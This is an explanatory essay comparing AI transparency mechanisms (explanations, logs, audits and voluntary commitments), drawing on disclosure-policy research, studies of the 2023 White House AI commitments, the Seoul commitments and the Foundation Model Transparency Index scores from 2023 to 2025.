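# Making AI systems transparent: built-in explanations, logs and audits compared with voluntary disclosure

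## What the mechanisms are and how their effects can be measured

Transparency in artificial intelligence means that people outside the team running an AI system can find out how the system works, what it has done and how the company behind it manages the risks. A company can promise openness and publish this information voluntarily. The information can also be available regardless of the company's wishes, because the software records events as it runs, produces explanations with its outputs, or has to pass an inspection.

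The argument for built-in mechanisms is that a company can easily make a promise and drop it once it becomes inconvenient, whereas a record made at the time is hard to undo. The argument against them is that a record protects people only if someone reads it, and a statement required by law can be as empty as a voluntary one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on regulating the most capable models, acknowledges that transparency "in itself does not guarantee accountability or redress". It notes that some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for the pursuit of openness without any substantive change.

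### One refused loan

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to screen loan applications. The company that built the system is its developer, and the bank is its deployer because it uses the system on other people. The system estimates each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone above 12 percent, so an applicant at 13 percent is turned down. How much she or anyone else can learn about that refusal depends on which transparency mechanism is in place.

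A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. For example, the bank might have promised on its website to test the system for bias every year. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 have the same form. Anyone can read the bank's promise, but it contains no information about the applicant, and she cannot tell from it whether the bank ran the test or what the results were.

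Disclosure is broader and covers any information about a system or company that the company releases to the public, a regulator or a user, whether by choice or because it has to. For example, the developer may publish a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. If the card reports that the model overestimates the risk of default among people with short credit histories, a journalist or a rival bank can use that finding, but a loan applicant learns only that the error may have affected her. The card will probably describe the training data only in outline. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an outsider needs a large random sample of the data, or all of it, to check whether it represents the population. Representative data are also neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased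 model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others in training.

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, given by the system or alongside it. The refusal letter might list a short credit history and high card balances. Of the mechanisms, only this one is mainly for the applicant, who can pay down a card and try again. The weak point of explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which they name the factors that determined the output. If her three changes of job pushed the estimate from 11 percent to 13 and the letter leaves them out, she will pay off the card for nothing. Her letter also doesn't show whether the bank lent to a neighbour with the same balances.

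A log is a record of events that a system makes automatically as it runs. For this application, it would include the time, the model version, the input figures, the resulting estimate, and whether an employee looked at the case. That is enough to catch a typing error, such as an income entered as 4,200 when the form had 42,000. The bank's engineers routinely see the log, and a regulator or court can see it if it has the power to request it, but the applicant normally cannot. A log records only what its designers chose to include, and even a complete list of inputs and outputs does not explain why the model weighs a short credit history as it does.

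Whoever keeps a log may also be able to edit it. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that any later change is detectable. Typically, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the codes after it fail to match. This method does not detect information that was wrong when it was recorded, such as an incorrect income.

The last mechanism is the audit, in which a system or company is examined against a stated standard by its owner or an outsider. An auditor might compare refusal rates across 10,000 past applications, or submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Either test could show that the system refuses women more often than men with the same finances, which the applicant could not have worked out from her letter or her log entry. Neither would establish whether she should have received the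 loan. The findings go to whoever commissioned the audit, possibly only the bank, so the terms of the audit matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, distinguishes levels of assurance, treats the auditor's access and independence as separate requirements, and considers alternatives to having the audited company pay.

### Where information comes from and what compels it

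The contrast "built-in or voluntary" combines two questions. The first is whether the system recorded the information or the company stated it. The second is whether there was any compulsion, which may come from a contract, a law or a court. The answers vary independently, as the loan system shows.

| What compels it | Recorded by the system or held in its files | Stated by the company |
|---|---|---|
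| Nothing | The bank keeps logs for its own engineers | The bank promises yearly bias tests; the developer chooses to publish a system card |
| A contract | The developer's terms of sale oblige the bank to keep logs | The developer warrants to the bank that it ran certain tests |
| A law | The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs in high-risk systems, credit scoring among them | California's AB 2013 requires a public summary of the training data of generative AI |
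| A court | A judge orders the bank to hand over the log entry | The bank answers a plaintiff's questions under oath |

By definition, a voluntary commitment belongs in one cell of this table. Explanations can belong in either column, since software may calculate the reasons from the model's arithmetic or an employee may write them. Audits draw on both kinds of material and can fall in any of the four rows: the bank may choose to have one, an investor may require one by contract, New York City's law on hiring software requires one, and a court settlement can impose one.

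Courts can let people examine a company's data directly instead of relying on the company's summary of it. Shen and colleagues cite a US district court that let data owners inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use.

The legal requirements in the table are also weaker than they look. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. According to Shen and colleagues, enforcement would probably run through California's general law on unfair competition, with civil penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that describes its data candidly also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it over copyright or privacy, so a vague summary may well be the rational choice.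 Outsiders would struggle to disprove such a summary. Querying a model, for example, will not reveal whether the people in its training data consented.

### From information to changed behaviour

These mechanisms can change what happens to the next applicant only if each of several steps follows. A person or system must produce accurate information, and someone with some power over the company must then read it and act on it. The company must then respond by improving its practices rather than its image.

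Researchers studying disclosure laws outside AI have used much the same chain for two decades. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call it an "action cycle", in which a rule requires organisations to disclose new information, users notice it and change what they do, and the organisations notice that change and respond. Their main claim is that people use new information when it fits their routine, reaching them at the time and place where they already make the decision and in the format they already use for it. Companies respond when users' reactions affect something managers care about. Of eight American disclosure systems, they rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, extended the work to eighteen policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or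 even counterproductive.

One of the eight, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, is close to the loan example. The law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, makes American banks report their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. It can work even if applicants never read the figures, because advocacy groups have used them in negotiations with particular banks and regulators weigh them when a bank asks permission to merge. Fung and colleagues rate the law highly effective, citing research that links it to better access to mortgages for minority groups in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from disclosure alone, since regulators also had power over mergers.

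Report cards on hospital safety failed because few patients read them. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others, so patients had good reason to want the information. But few patients knew the cards existed. Most kept asking their doctors and families, and many had little choice of hospital anyway. A person refused a loan is in a rather similar position, because she makes borrowing decisions seldom, in a hurry, and with few alternatives.

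Publishing information in a new place can have an effect even when its content stays the same. American mine-safety records had been on a government website since 2000. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission repeat those records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent. The financial reports also brought the records to people who could sell the companies' shares. Mutual funds cut their holdings in quarters when a company reported an imminent danger, and funds that advertise social responsibility cut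 them most.

The information in a system card is also more useful to some readers than to others. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) note in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark scores may help AI researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers.

Fung and colleagues mostly assume that disclosed information is accurate, but food labels suggest that they should not. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. According to Shen and colleagues, the agency later gave up random sampling and obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. They present this history as a warning to people who want "nutrition labels" for AI, and claims about a training set are much harder to check than vitamin content.

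The best-measured success of mandatory disclosure is in drinking water. Since 1998, American water utilities have had to send their customers a yearly report listing any violations of health standards. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched utilities subject to different publication rules and followed their violations from 1990 to 2001. The duty to disclose cut health violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted for at least the four years of disclosure that the data cover. It made little clear difference whether a utility had to mail the report to every household or only print it in a newspaper.

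Customers seem to have had little to do with the result. Most cannot switch supplier, and the effect was no larger where customers were richer or leaned towards one political party. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities discovered problems when they had to measure and report, and then fixed them, although the researchers could not observe this directly. If they are right, a reporting requirement can change behaviour even if no outsider reads the reports. For example, a bank that has to calculate its refusal rates by sex may discover a problem that no manager had known about.

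The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a more relevant example of failure than any label, because it was a voluntary commitment. Members of the industry's trade association signed up to codes of conduct that included preventing pollution, but before 2002 no outsider certified that they kept them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants of non-members, in a period when plants in general were cutting theirs by 4 percent a year. This is evidence against promises without certification, but it doesn't show that independently checked promises would have done as badly.

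### Three outcomes and three ways to measure them

A transparency mechanism can work by changing disclosure, practice or the system itself. Disclosure changes when the company publishes more. Practice changes when the company acts differently, for example when the bank has an employee review every refusal within two points of the threshold. The system changes when the product's own outputs or actions differ, for example when the same application that scored 13 percent last year scores 11 percent this year.

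Any of these can occur without the others. The bank can publish a long fairness report without changing the model, or retrain the model without telling anyone. The change can also be for the worse. When American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it, because a manufacturer runs little risk of a penalty for over-reporting, and people with the allergy had fewer products they could eat. Fung and colleagues say that a policy has *effects* if it changes behaviour, but is *effective* only if the change serves the policy's purpose.

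The simplest measure is a compliance score, the share of items on a checklist that a company has met. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers this way on what they publish. Such a score can show a change in disclosure, and it can also show a change in practice if the checklist covers conduct and somebody verifies the answers. But if a checklist covered only whether a food packet carried a vitamin figure, the 48 percent with wrong figures would have received full marks.

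A before-and-after comparison measures the outcome itself, but other changes over the same period may also have affected that outcome. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. That year, the county's rate of reported salmonella fell from 20.0 to 16.1 cases per 100,000 people, a drop of about a fifth. Taken alone, these figures make the grades look very effective.

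The remedy is to subtract the change in a group that the policy did not touch:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, and its rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0. The estimated effect of grading is then (16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3), or +4.4 cases per 100,000. By this estimate, Los Angeles did worse than it would have done without grades. Two counties over one year prove little, so this is not a good reason to believe that letter grades cause salmonella, but the fall in Los Angeles can no longer count as evidence for the policy.

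The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie had estimated that restaurant hygiene grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and *Full Disclosure* made restaurant grading its model of a policy that works. Jin and Leslie used the rest of California as their untreated group, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this was the wrong comparison. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently from a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading just as the grades came in. Northern California never had the outbreak, so it had no similar fall in illness. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect".

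In their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that there was a fall relative to California as a whole. They accept that it is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the eggs are the better explanation, because rates in both Los Angeles and Orange County were already falling in 1996, and it would be odd for a spillover to be twice as strong in Orange County as the effect in Los Angeles itself.

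The original study also reported better inspection scores and a shift in customers' demand, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. Restaurants may therefore have changed their practice without any detectable gain in health. Other evidence suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores they see while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest. A prominent alert reduced them by another 9 percent, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive a second.

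Good comparison groups are scarce in AI because only a handful of companies build the largest models, and a law or joint pledge tends to cover most of them at once. When only some companies sign a pledge, they already differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to correct for this problem, using factors that made firms more likely to join Responsible Care but didn't otherwise affect their pollution.

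Software has an advantage over restaurants because an examiner can run it again. Given access to both versions of the loan model, an auditor can feed last year's applications through each and count how many decisions change. This measures the change in the system directly, without an untreated group. To learn whether the audit, the law or the promise caused the change, the auditor would still need to compare the bank with one that had faced none of them.

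## The White House commitments of 2023 and what companies did about them

The White House commitments are the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Leading firms made public promises, and no outsider was responsible for checking that they kept them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

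The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each major new model, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

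In the July version, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the September signers, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and names nobody to monitor the signers.

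### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and applied them to all 16 signers, which gave 480 scores. A company received 1 if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

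The average score was 53 percent (52 percent in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025). OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent.

| Commitment | Average score | Part that the fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Marking sound: 14 of 16 |
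| Public reports | 64% | Safety evaluations covering severe risks, and results of adversarial tests: 5 each |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Sharing information | 53% | Sharing non-public information with government: 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Covering every risk the text lists: 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |
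| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Setting up a bounty for model flaws: 4 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Detecting insider threats: Anthropic, plus Palantir by default |

There are also two versions of the result for model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks because it does not appear to build frontier models, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies at zero.

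Default marks, which companies received for promises that did not apply to them, matter more for the top row, where eight companies scored 100 percent because their flagship models produce no sound or images. Removing all default marks lowers the overall average only to about 50 percent. Some companies lose more, such as Nvidia, which drops from 50 percent to 42.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69 percent and the September signers 45 percent. The July signers' extra time to comply is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, and those six averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than when it signed. Forum membership also raised a company's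 score directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. That accounts for at most 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

### From the wording of a promise to a score

One indicator covers the companies' promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues passed a company if it publicly described an access control specific to weights, and did not count restrictions on data or code.

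OpenAI passed because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it for their work, but it got 0 because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Anthropic also got 0, because its security standard discusses tools for managing access without saying that they cover weights. Anthropic had earned both of the other points for weight security, and a company with a programme for catching insider threats seems unlikely to let any employee copy its models.

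Google received 1 for access controls that admit only staff with a business need. The published justification for that score doesn't mention weights either, so it is hard to see why Google passed and Cohere failed. Each such judgement changes a company's total by 3.3 points, which is the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Large differences in the ranking are therefore more reliable than small ones.

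### Silence, inaction and the missing comparison

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published too little about what it did. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, yet scored 0 on all three red-teaming indicators because it had not explained what the exercises covered. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since this would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators. The 17 percent is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect weights, but we can infer little from it about how well they protect them.

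A lack of public information is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when the company had promised to publish. This applies to the sixth commitment, on public reports, and partly to the first, because the companies also agreed to describe their red-teaming procedures in those reports. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as help with weapons.

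Even this failure is smaller than it looks. Several of the other eleven had published results on milder problems, such as toxic language. The July signers had also promised reports only for models beyond the industry's frontier, and the study judged Microsoft by Phi-4, a small model that almost certainly didn't qualify.

Some of the scoring is generous. Every company received a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each received the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public challenge.

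Two reviews disagreed about whether OpenAI's bug bounty program covers problems with the models themselves. In mid-2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who found that it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points, citing a 2023 document as evidence that the program included such problems. Although this promise is one of the easier ones to check, readers would have to go through the program's rules to find out whether OpenAI kept it.

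Establishing what the companies would have done without the commitments is even harder, because the study measured the signers once, after they had signed, and had no comparable group of companies that refused. Some points were also for conduct that predates the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a document from 2019, and two of Meta's points, for a climate partnership and a free course on deep learning, rest on documents from 2022. The average score of 53 percent therefore doesn't measure the effect of the commitments, which could account for anywhere from none to most of it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a promise, which none of the 16 companies had to do.

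### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments say these are quicker than legislation, leave companies free to try different methods, and let policymakers see how a rule works before enacting it. The defenders are clearly right about speed. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the president and vice president met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023. Seven companies had signed by the end of July. The EU's duties for AI in credit scoring, by contrast, will not apply until December 2027.

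The evidence on flexibility is less favourable. Companies can adapt a loosely worded promise to their business, but such a promise is also difficult to break. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The two scorers in the study disagreed on nearly a quarter of their judgements, and ambiguous wording was a main cause. The commitments were also much the same for every signer, although tailoring them to each company would have been the most helpful kind of flexibility. Firms that build few models of their own promised to guard model weights, while firms with large social networks promised nothing specific about those networks.

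The commitments had some influence as a trial for later rules. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the binding measure they were meant to prepare for. They had a more lasting influence on other texts, above all the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. A California law, SB 53, later gave legal force to the kind of safety framework promised there.

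A good trial should also give lawmakers results they can learn from. Here the main lesson came from outside researchers, who had to reconstruct two years of company conduct from press releases and model cards. If the White House had asked each signer for a progress report after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggest for future commitments, policymakers would have known much earlier which promises were too vague to test.

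### The Seoul commitments and Google's late system card

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the signers repeated most of the White House promises. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

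The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Paragraph VIII also commits signers to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Anyone can check whether a framework appeared on time, but the promise not to deploy is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them.

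Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a dispute over its reporting promises. Google had scored 86 percent for public reports in the study by Wang and colleagues. On 25 March 2025, less than three months after the study's cut-off, it released the new model without a system card, having advertised it as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". A spokesperson said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow at the production launch. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.

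The first card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave the results of specific evaluations, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new card mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In a footnote to a later edition of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google changes the model's name from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". This weakens the defence that the March release was only an experiment, because the April card seems to have described the same model that the public had been using since March. If so, Google did not need to wait for a finished product before documenting it.

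Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August that called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The wording supports Google on the delay, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a report. Even PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, accuses the company only of breaking the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment (*Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*).

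The group's other charge, that Google broke paragraph VIII, is stronger. In April, Google did not answer direct questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release, and named three outside companies that had also received it. The Seoul promise had some effect, because journalists and lawmakers could quote it, and their pressure led Google to disclose information it had withheld for five months. The disclosure came too late to change how Google tested the model before release.

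Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days after releasing the tool. By late August 2025, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Critics objected, but the White House text supports OpenAI, since it covers only models that surpass the existing frontier. Other models are not covered, even if millions of people use them.

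### Anthropic and the promise to pause

A company that releases a system card late has, at worst, broken a promise to publish. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further by committing the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

There is a reasonable argument for withdrawing the promise to pause. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies will build the most powerful models, and the world may be no safer. But this was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when competitors are close behind. If a company can withdraw its promise for that reason, governments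 and customers should give the promise little weight when deciding whether they need rules of their own.

This commitment did not last, even though Anthropic's record on disclosure had been among the best in the industry. The company scored 100 percent for public reports, and Wang and colleagues recommended that other companies copy its web page listing each of its commitments beside the steps it had taken.

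The Seoul commitments were little help. They still include the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold, but they also say that companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies explain the changes publicly. A company that openly revises its policy can therefore claim to have kept its word. Outsiders can at least see that a safeguard has gone, which they might not learn if the company quietly ignored its promise, but people who had relied on the pause had no way to enforce it.

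## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on a list of questions the researchers wrote. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can build many different products on. OpenAI scored only 35 on the index in 2025, compared with 83 percent on the promises it had made at the White House.

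The index measures only disclosure. The companies had never promised to answer its questions, so the scores show how much they will disclose when an outsider asks and publishes the results.

### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 yes-or-no indicators into three groups. "Upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. "Model" indicators cover its abilities, risks and release, and "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. The researchers judge each company by its flagship model.

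One upstream indicator requires a company to disclose its five largest sources of licensed data. The press has reported many licensing deals, but only IBM disclosed enough to earn the point. A model indicator covers what the model can do. In 2023 and 2024, almost any clear description of several abilities was enough, even one as vague as "text generation". Since 2025 a company has had to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last phase of training, and seven of the 13 companies did so.

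A company earns a point for disclosing information even if it is unflattering, so reporting high carbon emissions earns the same point as reporting low ones. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much electricity a training run used.

Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of them. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them, explain itself or publish new information. In 2025, this stage raised the average score by 9.7 points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

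Companies therefore earn some of their score by participating. The seven that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while the six for which the researchers had to gather the information averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the model's weights are available. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

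### Scores over three editions

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

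The average fell mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five companies from the 2024 edition, which had averaged 63, dropped out, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the overall average.

Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and 9 stayed the same. A few changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them, but most made points harder to get, so a company that published exactly as much as before could have lost points.

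Six companies have appeared in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The six companies' ranking within each year is more informative than the change in their scores, since all six faced the same questions. Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent of the six in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025. Harder questions can't easily explain that drop, since IBM and Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, improved despite them.

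Some companies also withheld facts that they had disclosed for an earlier model, which is a loss of information under any scoring method. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's fall is less clear-cut because its flagship changed from a small model with public weights in 2024 to a closed model in 2025, and by then the company had stopped writing its own report.

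The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. The closest thing to a successor is a narrower review by the non-profit Partnership on AI, which examined how 13 developers document the effects of their models after release (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

### What companies revealed when someone asked

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that the index changes what companies publish. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators, but this time the researchers asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 agreed. On average, each of the 14 released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44 instead of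 58.

The questions were the same as in 2023, and three companies were still using the same flagship model. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75, Meta's from 54 to 60 and OpenAI's from 48 to 49, so the effect of being asked for information varied widely. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate.

Some of the new information was substantial. The developer Writer, for example, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Developers earned other points more easily. Scores for disclosure about data labour, the work of writing and labelling training examples, rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because several developers stated that they used no outside workers. Of the developers that did use outside workers, only Stability AI said what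 it paid them.

Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about crediting the index with new disclosures, because companies rarely explain why they disclose something. The 14 companies also volunteered, and some told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted the information. Still, much of the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index, so it seems unlikely that they would all have published it that spring otherwise.

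Some of these gains did not last. AI21 Labs first disclosed its carbon emissions in 2024 but gave no figure for its new model in 2025. The share of companies willing to write a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses.

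### Did practice or the systems change?

Some evidence suggests that companies changed their practices, but nearly all of it concerns documentation. During the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs released the first model card for its flagship model, Jurassic-2, and Stability AI substantially revised the model card for its own flagship model. Wan and colleagues also report that companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports. These changes are real, but a company can make them without changing how it tests its models.

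Wang and colleagues found no public information about the security of model weights from 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Some of the companies that scored zero in the White House study probably had safeguards but hadn't described them. The new descriptions don't show whether any company improved its safeguards because the researchers asked.

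I know of no evidence that the index changed a model's outputs.

For both editions, the researchers read documents and did not test the models. AI21's score rose 50 points in 2024 with the same model as before, so disclosure can change greatly without any change in the system.

An interview study could at least show whether practice changed. Bommasani and colleagues cite one about a similar ranking, the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which scored 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. The researcher examined internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence.

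### Safety information about agents

Companies disclose more about their models' abilities than about their risks. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their flagship model's abilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. Companies have an incentive to disclose this way because good test results help sell a model and a list of its dangers may help someone sue.

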